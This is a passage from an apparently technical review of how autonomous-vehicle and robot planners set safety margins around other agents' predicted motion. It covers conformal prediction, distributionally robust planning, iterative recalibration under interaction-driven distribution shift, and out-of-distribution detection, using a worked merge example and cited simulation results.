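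The difference was smaller in a lane change, where the planners could replan as they drove. The worst-case planner finished 69 of 100 lane changes in time, and two planners that accepted a 5% risk finished 77 and 78. None of the planners collided. The two that accepted risk used learned probabilities, and according to the paper, its probabilistic guarantees no longer hold in that case. The worst-case planner prepares only for the decisions on its list, which does not include a driver speeding up to close the gap.

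### A multiple of the predicted uncertainty

Some models estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, so the margin can be wider for plans whose predictions are less certain. The main predictor that Zhu and colleagues tested was a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that returns a variance with each prediction. The variance is larger for inputs farther from the training examples.

A model trained on 5,000 examples from simulated races predicts the other car's next movement from the current state of both cars and the shape of the track ahead. To predict a full second ahead, the program simulates ten possible trajectories step by step, given the ego car's plan. The spread of these trajectories gives a standard deviation along the other car and another across it. The planner surrounds the other car with an ellipse and lengthens each half-axis by the standard deviation in that direction times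 γ, a factor the engineer chooses.

In simulation, with γ set to 0.5, 1 or 2, the ego car crashed in fewer than 10% of races, even when the other car blocked more or less aggressively than in the training data. Planners with simpler predictions and fixed buffers could not stay safe against the more aggressive blocking. On the real cars, Zhu and colleagues used γ = 1, which gave margins about as large as the 14-centimetre buffer. The ego car overtook four times in ten races, and its only collision was light wheel contact. Ten races is a small sample, but the results suggest that where a margin is centred can matter as much as its size.

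The method assumes that the predicted spread matches the spread of the real errors. Even if the errors are normally distributed, an ellipse of two standard deviations contains a two-dimensional error only 86% of the time, compared with 95% in one dimension. A standard deviation estimated from ten samples is also typically off by nearly a quarter.

Once the model is trained, its variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on what the other car did there. If an opponent in a familiar position behaves differently from the training data, the prediction will be wrong but the margin will be no wider. Far from all the data, the variance levels off at a value fixed in training, while the real error can keep growing.

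### A quantile of held-out errors

*Conformal prediction* sets the margin from the model's errors on held-out data, which was not used to train it. It needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the usual rule, which is to sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the maximum acceptable probability that the next error exceeds the margin. With 1,000 errors and an α of 15%, the position is 1,001 × 0.85 = 850.85, so the margin is the 851st smallest error.

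The rule works if the new error comes from the same source as the other 1,000, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 851st smallest is therefore at least 851/1,001, or 85.01%. Using the 850th would guarantee only 84.9%.

The symmetry requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Errors from the same drive often resemble one another, so an engineer can learn much less about the next driver from 1,000 errors recorded on ten drives than from 1,000 errors recorded with 1,000 different drivers.

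The number of errors in the sample also limits how low a failure rate the margin can guarantee. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 99 errors, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With 1,000 errors, no finite margin can guarantee a rate of 0.01%. A larger sample makes the margin at a given rate depend less on which errors were sampled, but does not necessarily make it smaller. With 1,000 errors and a target of 15%, the actual failure rate is usually between about 13% and 17%.

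Engineers can apply the rule to different kinds of error. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) computes a separate quantile for each step of the plan and uses it as the required distance at that step. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the difference between the robot's actual trajectory and the one the planner's model predicts. An automated car needs to allow for both kinds of error.

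The failure rate for a whole plan can be much higher than the failure rate for each step. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 15% chance of an error above the margin, and the steps are independent, all ten margins hold only 20% of the time. Errors along one plan tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure is probably higher, but the guarantee for single steps does not determine how much higher.

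Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, set margins that cover a whole run at once. They divide each error by a typical error for that step and agent, then record only the largest ratio in each run. They multiply the quantile of these ratios by the typical error to get a margin for each step. All the margins then hold simultaneously with the chosen probability, but they are usually larger at most steps.

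### The margin in the merging example

The constructed merge shows how differently these methods can behave. The required gap is 8 metres, and the model predicts a gap of 10 − *a* metres for a merge of firmness *a*. The recordings end at *a* = 1, and beyond that the true gap is only 13 − 4*a* metres.

With a margin *m*, the planner must satisfy 10 − *a* ≥ 8 + *m*, so the firmest merge it can choose is *a* = 2 − *m*.

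| Margin *m* (m) | Chosen firmness *a* | Error at that plan (m) | True gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | no plan | – | – |

A margin of 0.75 metres is enough, even though the model's error at the original plan was 3 metres. With this margin, the planner chooses a gentler merge, *a* = 1.25, where the error is only 0.75 metres. Up to *m* = 1, each extra metre of margin raises the predicted gap by 1 metre and reduces the error by 3 metres, so the true gap grows by 4 metres.

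The size of the margin should depend on the prediction error at the plan that the planner will choose once the margin is in place. If an engineer instead set the margin to the 3-metre error measured after a bad merge, the predicted gap would have to be at least 11 metres. Even the most hesitant merge has a predicted gap of only 10 metres, so the problem would become infeasible although a safe merge exists.

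The conformal margin fails in the opposite direction, by being too small. The model fits all the recorded merges perfectly, so all 1,000 held-out errors would be zero, and so would the margin, which is the 851st smallest of them. The planner would choose *a* = 2 and leave 5 metres. The conformal guarantee would still hold for merges like the recorded ones, but the planner would have chosen a different kind.

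A margin based on predicted uncertainty might do better, because it can grow as the plan moves away from the data, but the right rate of growth cannot be determined from the recordings. If the margin grows by 3 metres per unit of firmness beyond *a* = 1, as fast as the error, the planner stops at *a* = 1.25, as it does with the best fixed margin. If the margin grows by only 1 metre per unit, the planner goes on to *a* = 1.5 and leaves 7 metres.

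When the margin depends on the plan, the planner also has to solve a circular problem, because it needs the margin to choose the plan and the plan to look up the margin. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, handle this for a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. They divide the possible situations and plans into regions and calculate a conformal margin for each region. The required distance is 2 metres, and the failure rate is 15% at each step. The planner works as follows:

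1. It starts with a cautious plan and looks up the margins for that plan's region.
2. It holds those margins fixed and optimises the plan.
3. It looks up the margins again for the new plan.
4. If the new plan breaks the constraint with its own margins, the planner discards it and returns the previous plan.
5. If the new plan passes, the planner accepts it when no margin has shrunk, and otherwise repeats the process until the improvement is negligible.

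Starting from a cautious plan matters because it gives the planner a safe fallback. In the constructed merge, a planner that began at *a* = 2 and looked up a correct margin of 3 metres would find no plan, while one that began at *a* = 1 would still have a safe merge. But the method can only look up margins for regions that contain held-out data, and the constructed merge has no such data beyond *a* = 1.

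### Does a more accurate model need a smaller margin?

A model with a lower average error can need a smaller or larger margin, depending on which errors the improvement removes. Suppose one model is wrong by 0.4 metres in every one of 1,000 held-out merges. A newer model is wrong by 0.1 metres in 900 of them and by 2 metres in the other 100, where the driver refused to yield. The average error falls from 0.4 to 0.29 metres. If the allowed failure rate is 15%, the conformal margin falls from 0.4 to 0.1 metres. If it is 5%, the margin rises from 0.4 to 2 metres, because it is set by the 951st smallest error.

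The smaller margin does not protect against any of the drivers who refused, because they make up only 10% of the data and the margin is allowed to fail in 15% of cases. This is a particular problem for response models, since refusals are rare and are when the ego car most needs the extra distance.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in their pedestrian simulation. Prediction errors were large when the car travelled at 14 to 15 metres per second, but the held-out data contained many more examples from lower speeds. When they used large regions that mixed fast and slow driving, the many small errors at low speed lowered the margin for high speed. Collisions became more frequent as the regions grew. The overall failure rate can still be correct, because overly wide margins at low speed offset overly narrow ones at high speed.

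Using smaller regions takes more data, because each region needs enough held-out errors of its own. Wang and colleagues had 200,000 simulated samples for this purpose. For real merges, an engineer may have only a few examples of firm cut-ins in front of a reluctant driver.

A probability bound also gives no protection against changes it does not allow for. Rahaman and colleagues simulated a robot in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents and aimed for margins that would hold in 90% of runs. They then made the other agents slightly faster and changed where they were heading. When the robot did not update its plan, violations were frequent with the original margins. Replanning prevented many of the collisions, even where the margins covered the errors less often than intended.

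The study's remedy is to enlarge the margin further, based on a limit on how far the error distribution can shift. In all ten test conditions, the enlarged margins covered the errors at least about as often as intended, and the robot was almost always safe. But an engineer has to know or estimate that limit, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. The guarantee also assumes that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step, which a larger margin makes less likely. The shifts in this study did not depend on the robot's own motion. When other agents react to a wider margin, the errors used to set it may need to be measured again.

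The planner's search is another source of mismatch. Thind and colleagues found in their chemical-plant tests that a margin that covers most errors at random inputs can miss most errors at the solutions an optimiser picks. A conformal margin calculated from recorded plans has the same weakness, because the planner does not choose its plans at random.

However, a margin based on position error can be larger than necessary, because some position errors barely change the distance between the cars. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same point with a simulated avoidance task, where some large prediction errors create little risk for the manoeuvres available to the ego agent. Under a minimum-distance constraint, two of the comparison methods left no feasible plan, while the paper's own methods still found plans with low objective values.

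An engineer could therefore measure how much the model overestimates the distance instead of the error in the car's predicted position. But the overestimate depends on the ego plan, so a value measured on recorded plans may not apply to a new one.

### Preparing for a range of probabilities

A distance margin suits small errors in position. It is less suited to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether another driver brakes, because a margin wide enough for a driver who does not brake may leave no room to merge. A planner can instead allow for error in the estimated probability of each decision. *Distributionally robust* planning does this by planning for the worst of all the probability distributions close to the learned one.

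The 2026 road-crossing planner of Börve and colleagues uses this approach. It uses *n* recorded decisions to estimate the probability that a driver will brake or drive on. It then forms an *ambiguity set* of all distributions within a certain Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the estimate. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. As *n* increases, the set shrinks and the planner becomes less cautious.

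The size of the set comes from a bound *r* on the average KL divergence between the true and learned distributions. For the simple model in the experiment,

*r* = (*BR*/√*n*)(2 + √(2 ln(2/α))).

*B* and *R* limit the size of the model's inputs and parameters, and α is the probability that the bound fails. With *BR* = 18, as in the experiment, and α = 0.1, *r* is about 80/√*n*.

That bound applies on average across situations, but the planner needs a set for the situation it is in. Börve and colleagues therefore use a wider set, with radius √*r*, and prove that it contains the true probabilities with probability at least (1 − √*r*)(1 − α). This lower bound is about 65% with a million samples and about 85% with a billion.

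Halving the radius takes 16 times as much data. Suppose the model estimates a 5% chance that the driver will drive on. The planner has to allow for a chance of up to 28% with a million samples, and still up to 13% with a billion.

In the simulated test, both vehicles start 15 metres from the crossing at 20 km/h. The planner looks six seconds ahead and must keep the probability of coming closer than 3 metres at or below 10%. It plans only once, with a separate branch for each sequence of decisions the driver could make. Börve and colleagues compared this planner with a worst-case planner and with one that knew the true probabilities.

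| Planner | Samples | Expected cost | Ego crosses first | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | – | 188.55 | 1.71% | 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1,000 | 45.32 | 50.00% | about 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 million | 30.50 | 50.31% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.90% | 1.22% |
| True probabilities known | – | 18.85 | 58.76% | 2.92% |

With more data, the ego vehicle crosses first more often and its expected cost falls, but it also breaks the distance constraint more often. This is intentional, because the planner may take up to a 10% risk of breaking the constraint and uses more of that allowance as its estimate improves. Even the planner with the true probabilities stays well below 10%, partly because the method overestimates the risk to make the problem easier to solve.

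Most of the improvement over the worst-case planner appears with only 1,000 samples, but the theorem gives no guarantee at that sample size. It requires *r* to be below 1, and the formula gives 2.5, or 1.8 with the most lenient choice of α. The near-zero violation rate at 1,000 samples is therefore a simulation result that the theorem does not guarantee. Part of the fall in cost may also come from a difference in objectives, since the worst-case planner weights every branch equally, however unlikely.

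Even with a billion samples, the guarantee applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution as the recordings, and a planner may steer into situations that the recordings rarely contain. It also assumes that the learned model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and that the planner already has a correct model of how a driver moves after deciding to brake or drive on. The guarantee does not cover a planner that keeps replanning, which Börve and colleagues leave to future work. They also suggest that their bounds may be much too conservative, in which case tighter bounds could reduce the data needed.

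### When the margin is only a penalty

A large margin can leave the planner without any feasible plan, so some planners treat the margin as a preference. Zhu and colleagues multiply the margin by 1 − ε. The planner chooses ε between 0 and 1 and incurs a penalty that grows with ε. The margin shrinks from its full size at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 1, but the predicted positions must always satisfy the original distance constraint. This suits racing, where a driver may accept some risk to overtake.

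The guarantees for conformal and worst-case margins assume that the planner keeps the whole margin. If the planner can trade some of the margin for time, the actual margin depends on how much time a closer pass would save. The planner is most likely to make this trade in a tight merge, where the time saved is large and a prediction error is most dangerous.

In the constructed merge, the size of the penalty determines whether the planner keeps its margin. Suppose each unit of firmness is worth 1 point to the planner. Giving up the whole 0.75-metre margin raises the firmness from 1.25 to 2, a gain of 0.75 points. The planner keeps the margin if the penalty is 1 point times ε, leaving a true gap of 8 metres, but gives it up if the penalty is half a point times ε, leaving 5 metres.

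A penalty proportional to ε² has a different problem. The planner always gives up a little of the margin, because the first small reduction adds almost no penalty. With a penalty of 1.5ε², it cuts the 0.75-metre margin by a quarter, chooses *a* = 1.44 and leaves a true gap of 7.25 metres.

A larger margin can even make the merge less safe. With a margin of 3 metres and a penalty of 1 point times ε, the planner gains 2 points by going from the most hesitant merge to *a* = 2, and the penalty for doing so is at most 1 point. It gives up the entire margin and leaves a gap of 5 metres, although the same penalty protected the 0.75-metre margin. If the penalty is 4 points times ε, the planner gives up only a third of the margin, the minimum needed to find any plan, so it chooses *a* = 0 and leaves a gap of 10 metres.

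## What if the margin changes how the other agent behaves?

Adding a safety margin changes how the ego agent drives, which can change how other people react. Suppose an engineer records merges on the slip road by a planner with no margin. The car moves over promptly, and the response model's error is at most half a metre in 85% of merges, so the engineer sets the margin to half a metre. The car now drifts towards the lane more slowly, and some drivers take longer to decide whether it is merging. In new recordings, half a metre covers fewer than 85% of the errors, and covering 85% would take 0.75 metres. With that margin, the car would hesitate even more, and the drivers' behaviour would change again.

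This is an *interaction-driven distribution shift*, a change in the second agent's behaviour caused by a change in the ego agent's planning policy. It breaks conformal prediction's assumption that old and new errors are exchangeable, because new errors tend to be larger than the held-out ones once the half-metre margin is in use. Recording more merges without the margin would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantile.

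The shift can also leave the margin larger than it needs to be. If the margin keeps the car so far away that nobody needs to react, the model's errors shrink.

A calibrated margin can cause the violation it is meant to prevent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example with only one robot, which moves along a line and must stay to the right of zero. The robot's model has the controls backwards, so a command meant to push it right pushes it left. The calibration runs are all safe because they use a constant command that happens to move the robot right. But when the robot nears zero, a controller with the resulting margin commands a strong push to the right, and a larger margin makes that push stronger, which drives the robot left past zero.

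### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit, in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, deal with the shift by calibrating again and again:

1. Run the planner with its current margins, which start at zero, and record a batch of encounters.
2. For each step of the forecast, find the largest prediction error in each encounter.
3. Calculate the conformal quantile of these errors for each step.
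4. Set each new margin to (1 − γ) times the old margin plus γ times the new quantile. This smooths the changes, and γ was 0.8 or 0.9 in the main tests.
5. Repeat until the margins barely change.

If the margins stop changing, the planner that produced the last batch of data is the same one that will be deployed. The errors in that data and the errors in deployment then come from the same distribution, so the conformal guarantee applies. Until then, each set of margins is computed from data collected with a planner that used different margins, and the guarantee does not cover it.

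Whether the margins settle depends on two sensitivity constants. One limits how much the encounters change when the margins change, and the other limits how much the calculated margins change when the encounters change. If their product is below 1, the process is a *contraction*, meaning each round changes the margins less than the round before. The margins then approach a single set of values, called a fixed point, wherever they start.

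In the slip-road example, suppose a margin of *m* metres leads to an 85% error of 0.5 + 0.5*m* metres. Without smoothing, the margins go from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and approach 1 metre. If each metre of margin instead added 1.2 metres to the error, the margins would go from 0 to 0.5, 1.1 and 1.82 and keep growing until no plan was feasible, and smoothing would only slow the growth.

Smoothing does help when the margins overshoot. Suppose wider margins reduce the error, so that it equals 2.2 − 1.2*m*. A margin of 1 metre would match the error it produces, but without smoothing, a starting margin of 0.9 leads to 1.12, 0.86 and 1.17, and the swings keep growing. With γ = 0.8, the margins go to 1.08, 0.94 and 1.04 and settle towards 1 metre.

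Binny and Dixit argue that both constants should be well behaved under mild conditions, such as a planner whose solution changes smoothly with its constraints. Those conditions may not hold in a merge, where a slightly larger margin can make the planner go behind a car instead of in front of it. The quantile can also jump. Suppose the error is zero when a driver yields and 3 metres when a driver refuses. If refusals rise from 14.9% to 15.1%, the average error rises by only 6 millimetres, but the margin that covers 85% of errors jumps from zero to 3 metres.

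### Results with two and three agents

In the simulations, cars start on a circle and drive to goals roughly on the opposite side, so their paths tend to cross. The planner computes motion one second ahead, in ten steps. A recurrent network predicts the other cars' movements from their past motion, but it does not receive the ego car's plan, so their reactions to a new plan appear as prediction errors.

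One method calibrates once, on 1,000 encounters. The iterative method uses four batches of 250, and a variant of it also retrains the network in every round. With two agents, only the ego car uses margins, which are allowed to miss the other car's real position up to 15% of the time. With three agents, all the cars use margins and the limit is 10%. Each method had 200 test runs. A run succeeds if the ego car reaches its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collides.

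| Agents | Method | Collisions | Success | Real position outside margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | 43.0% | 57.0% | – |
| 2 | One calibration | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | Iterative | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.35% |
| 2 | Iterative, network retrained | 1.5% | 97.0% | 4.1% |
| 3 | No margin | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| 3 | One calibration | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| 3 | Iterative | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
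| 3 | Iterative, network retrained | 0% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

With two agents, the single calibration was far too cautious. The ego car strayed about twice as far from its reference path as with the iterative method, and some runs ended in deadlock. Iteration raised the number of successful runs from 181 to 193. The three methods with margins had zero, one and three collisions, which is too few to rank them on safety. Iterating mainly improved efficiency in this test.

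Some intermediate rounds were less safe than the final one. There were no collisions after the first calibration, but the collision rate was 6.5% after the second, then 2.5% and finally 0.5%. The rate probably rose because the second calibration used data from a car that kept well clear of the other one, so those encounters were calmer than the ones that the smaller margins then produced. The first batch of data came from a planner with no margin, which collided in more than 40% of runs. This is harmless in a simulator, but nobody could collect data this way on a road.

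With three agents, the single calibration instead made the margin too small, and the miss rate was 40.4% against a limit of 10%. The reported rates for each forecast step are all multiples of 1/600, so they probably count each of the three agents once per run. If so, a miss means that the error exceeded the margin at some time during the run, and the rate doesn't measure how much of the time this happened. Iteration brought the rate down to 11.0%, still slightly above the limit. It did not raise the success rate, and successful runs took longer (13.3 seconds on average, compared with 11.0). Retraining the network as well gave the best results.

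The three-agent margins also never settled. The stopping rule ended the process after four rounds, but the margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit let it continue without retraining the network. The swings were larger with less smoothing. The second round was the best, with 9.8% misses and 89.5% success, and success fell to 81.0% in the third. Binny and Dixit describe the fixed point as unstable. A contraction would have kept the margins close to the fixed point, apart from sampling noise, so the condition for the guarantee probably failed here. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the margins have converged.

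### Allowing for the reaction in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee in every round, which they call an episode. They also recalibrate each time, but they add a term for how far the second agent's motion could change when the ego plan changes. The next margin must satisfy

*r*(next) ≥ *q* + *β* × (change in plan).

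Here *q* is the conformal quantile of the errors under the current plan, using the largest error from each run. The change in plan is the largest difference between the old and new control inputs at any step. *β* is the most the second agent's position can shift per unit of that difference. If a pedestrian would have stayed within *q* of the predicted path under the old plan, the same pedestrian will stay within the larger margin under the new one. This method, *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, treats the reaction as a disturbance of limited size that may act in the worst possible direction.

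The new plan depends on the new margin, so the planner has to find both together. It can search for the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality. Alternatively, it can use a constant κ, which limits how far the second agent's motion changes for each metre of change in the margin. If κ is below 1 and *r* is the current margin, the next margin is:

- (*q* + κ*r*)/(1 + κ) if *q* is no larger than *r*
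- (*q* − κ*r*)/(1 − κ) if *q* is larger than *r*

The first formula is a weighted average, so the margin shrinks only part of the way towards *q*. The second overshoots *q*, so with κ = 0.6, a margin of 1 metre and a quantile of 1.2 metres, it sets the next margin to 1.5 metres.

#### What the guarantee requires

The limit *β* comes from a *Lipschitz* assumption. For a person with given intentions, a change in the ego car's motion may change the person's motion by at most *β* times as much. Decisions about yielding break this assumption. On the slip road, a driver who keeps going is 4 metres further forward after three seconds than one who yields. If changing the ego car's speed by 0.01 metres per second reverses the decision, *β* must be at least 400 metres for each metre per second. An even smaller change could reverse another driver's decision, so no finite *β* is large enough.

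Smooth reactions can also give a very large *β*, because a difference at one step carries over into the next. For the paper's pedestrian simulation, the formula gives a *β* of about 190 metres for each metre per second over a five-second plan, even if the car and pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 metres apart. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be much too conservative and suggest estimating *β* from trial plans with different margins, though this lowers the confidence in the guarantee. On a real road, those trials would include margins that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

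The method also needs a starting margin that is already safe. The paper suggests choosing one large enough for any plan the ego agent might use, which amounts to a worst-case bound. In the merge, a car with such a margin would start by waiting on the ramp. To switch from waiting to merging, a large change of plan, the car would need a large allowance for the drivers' reactions.

Finally, the plans are *open-loop*, meaning that the planner fixes all the control inputs in advance and the ego agent carries them out without responding to what others do. Each episode repeats the same plan many times to collect data. This could suit a robot that makes the same crossing every day, but the guarantee does not cover a receding-horizon planner, which replans from new observations. The 2026 paper extends the method to controllers that respond to the robot's current state, but it deals with uncertainty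 in the model of the controlled system, not in another agent's reaction.

### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

The target in both case studies was to keep the other agents within the margin in at least 90% of runs, with 95% confidence that the calibration data was not misleading. Requiring that confidence makes the margins larger, so with 1,000 calibration runs the margin uses the 939th smallest error, while the ordinary conformal rule would use the 901st.

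In the first study, a simulated pedestrian walks at half a metre per second and moves away from the car, faster when the car is closer. The prediction leaves out this reaction. The required distance is 0.8 metres. Over 20 episodes, the margin shrank from a large starting value to about 0.78 metres and the planner's cost fell, while the pedestrian's motion and the separation both met the 90% target.

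With recalibration in each episode but no extra term, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the margin had settled. A car that keeps far away hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so the errors are small, which makes the next margin small too. The car then passes close by, and the pedestrian moves further than the margin allows for. Two methods that calculated the quantile only once ended with margins of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell almost to zero.

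The simulated pedestrian reacts by moving away from the car, which usually increases the separation, so these misses were not necessarily distance violations. A pedestrian who sped up to cross first would be a harder test.

In the second study, one quadcopter flew among five others, with a starting margin of 8 metres and κ set to 0.6. The first quantile was about 1.31 metres, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the margin had fallen to 1.02 metres. The score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

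However, all four methods in this study, including two that held the margin at about 1.31 metres, kept the required distance in every test run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour little. The study therefore supports shrinking the margin to make faster progress, but gives no evidence that the extra term prevents violations.

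The theory's convergence guarantee requires κ to be below 1/3, so it did not cover this study. The margin probably settled anyway because it kept shrinking. The stricter condition comes from the formula for growing margins, which can overshoot. Each episode also has its own 5% chance of misleading calibration data. Over 20 episodes these chances add up to 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee that every episode will meet the target.

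In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) give more direct evidence that the extra term matters. They simulated teams of three ground robots and three drones moving in formation around obstacles. The robots' margins allowed for errors in predicted acceleration, with a coverage target of 90%. Without a term for the shift, coverage fell below the target after the first update, and a larger share of robots collided. When each robot allowed for changes in its own margin but not in the others', coverage for the drones eventually fell below the target too. All the robots ran software the researchers had chosen, so their reactions are easier to bound than those of strangers in traffic.

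### What the two methods assume and promise

| | Binny and Dixit | Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | Zero | One already known to be safe |
| Main assumption | The product of two sensitivity constants is below 1 | A known limit on how far the second agent's motion can change |
| Ego agent's plan | Replanned at every step | Fixed in advance |
| When the guarantee applies | Once the margins have converged | In every episode, if a feasible plan exists |
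| Condition for convergence | The same product below 1 | κ below 1/3 |

The first method is easier to run because it needs no value for either constant, but its early rounds can be dangerous, so it is best suited to a simulator whose drivers behave realistically. The second suits a real robot better when the robot has to be safe while it collects data, if someone can supply a trustworthy limit on the reactions. Both methods still require some knowledge of how strongly other people respond.

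Recalibration also has a general limit. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study predictors whose use changes the data they have to predict, as when a bank's lending rule affects who defaults. Their sensitivity *L* limits how much outcome probabilities can change per unit of change in the predictor. If *L* is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee both the chosen coverage and a useful prediction in every such setting. A useless prediction rules nothing out, like a margin so large that the second agent could be anywhere.

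When *L* is below 1, the guarantee is possible but takes about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at *L* = 0.5 and 100 times as much at *L* = 0.9. The feedback magnifies small errors, turning a difference of δ between two possible environments into δ/(1 − *L*) once the system settles. These are worst-case results, so a particular planner may do better. *L* differs from the constants in the two planning methods, so the thresholds are not interchangeable.

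This way of measuring the shift suits yielding decisions better than a distance limit. If a new plan changes what 2% of drivers do, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points, even if each of those drivers ends up 4 metres from where they would have been. But an engineer would still have to know what percentage of drivers the plan affects.

This effort may be unnecessary if the ego agent is cautious enough. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, argues that interaction effects are usually small when safety margins are conservative, because a cautious car hardly changes what pedestrians do. The quadcopter study fits this argument, but merging does not, because a merging car needs other drivers to change what they do. In Binny and Dixit's three-agent test, adding margins alone raised the miss rate to four times its limit.

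The survey also describes methods that adjust the margin during use. Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the margin after misses and reduces it when there are none. It can follow a shift without modelling the reaction, but it usually guarantees only the average miss rate over a long period, so misses could still cluster during merges. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) enlarges the margin only around vehicles whose behaviour looks unlike the training data. The planner estimates the size of the shift while driving and allows for every distribution within that distance, so underestimating the shift can leave the margin too small.

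## Can the planner detect an unfamiliar situation?

A margin covers the kinds of error that engineers measured when they set it. If the car encounters an unfamiliar situation, the planner will keep using the same margin unless it receives a warning signal. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unfamiliar each situation is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The detector can test the present scene, including the road, the weather, and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby. It can also test the candidate ego plan about to go into the response model, and whether the second agent moves as predicted. Checks on the scene or the plan can raise an alarm before the ego agent commits to anything, but the check on the second agent has to wait until that agent moves.

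### An unfamiliar plan in a familiar scene

In the constructed merge, only the planner's choice of *a* = 2 falls outside the recordings, so a check of the road and the traffic would detect nothing unfamiliar.

The plan can also make up most of the model's input. The racing network of Rabbani and colleagues takes 48 numbers. Four describe the second car's current state, four describe the ego car's, and 40 describe the ego car's planned states over the next ten steps, so a check on the current scene covers only eight of the 48.

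Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compared detectors of unfamiliar situations on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and chooses only how to steer. They trained a world model on 1,000 safe drives, none of which entered a forbidden area, and tested how well each detector helped identify unsafe states, including those from which the car could no longer avoid that area. They identified 56% of the unsafe states with a detector that judged only the predicted state, and 87% with the same kind of detector when it judged the state together with the steering command.

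The predicted state was a poor guide because such models tend to predict familiar-looking states even from unfamiliar inputs. In one example, a car drove into an area missing from the model's data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot. A response model's errors can be hard to notice for the same reason. After a reckless cut-in, it may predict that the other driver will brake gently, which looks like ordinary driving.

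Checking the proposed action can also give an earlier warning. *ReAP* (2026) describes a robot arm with one monitor for camera images and another for the action the robot is about to take. In two example failures, the action monitor raised its alarm first, and in a third, the camera monitor never raised one. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the action monitor is earlier.

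*Plan-R1* (2025) offers some evidence that unfamiliar ego motion does little harm. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 metres to the ego car's state increased the error in other cars' predicted final positions by only 0.58 metres. But a model that ignored the ego car would do even better on this test and be useless for predicting who will yield. As in other tests on recordings, the other drivers had not reacted to the altered ego motion.

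### Distance from the data and disagreement between models

The most direct detector measures how far an input lies from the nearest training examples. A related detector fits a probability density to the training inputs and flags inputs where the density is low. In the constructed merge, either detector could flag the plan with *a* = 2 before the car moved.

Neither would flag a driver who is looking at a phone. The scene and the plan are ordinary, so the score stays low even though the driver fails to brake. Distances are also hard to define when there are many inputs. The racing network's 48 numbers mix metres, metres per second and radians, so an engineer has to decide how much an odd heading counts compared with an odd speed.

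Another approach trains several networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. Seo and colleagues measure this difference by calculating the uncertainty of the networks' combined prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty of their separate predictions. If every network gives the driver a 50% chance of yielding, the result is zero, because the predictions match even though each is uncertain. If half the networks give a 100% chance and the other half give 0%, the result is large.

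In the steering test, this measure identified 95% of the unsafe states and correctly passed 93% of the safe ones. Like a density check, it can provide a warning before the second agent reacts. It fails when all the models make the same mistake. If every model in the constructed merge is a straight line, they all learn that the reaction adds 3*a* metres. Their predictions at *a* = 2 are then identical, and all are wrong by 3 metres. Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, but networks with the same design and data can still share a bias.

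Ensembles are also slow. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) reports that an ensemble took 38.7 milliseconds, while a single network with a running check on its errors took 5.1. A planner that tests many plans would incur this delay repeatedly.

Both kinds of detector need a threshold. Seo and colleagues set theirs with conformal prediction, using held-out examples of familiar behaviour. This limits how often the detector flags familiar behaviour, but gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar cases it misses, because there are no examples of those to calibrate on. Raising the threshold by 0.3 on the detector's scale reduced the share of unsafe states it identified from 95% to 43%.

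### Running tests on prediction errors

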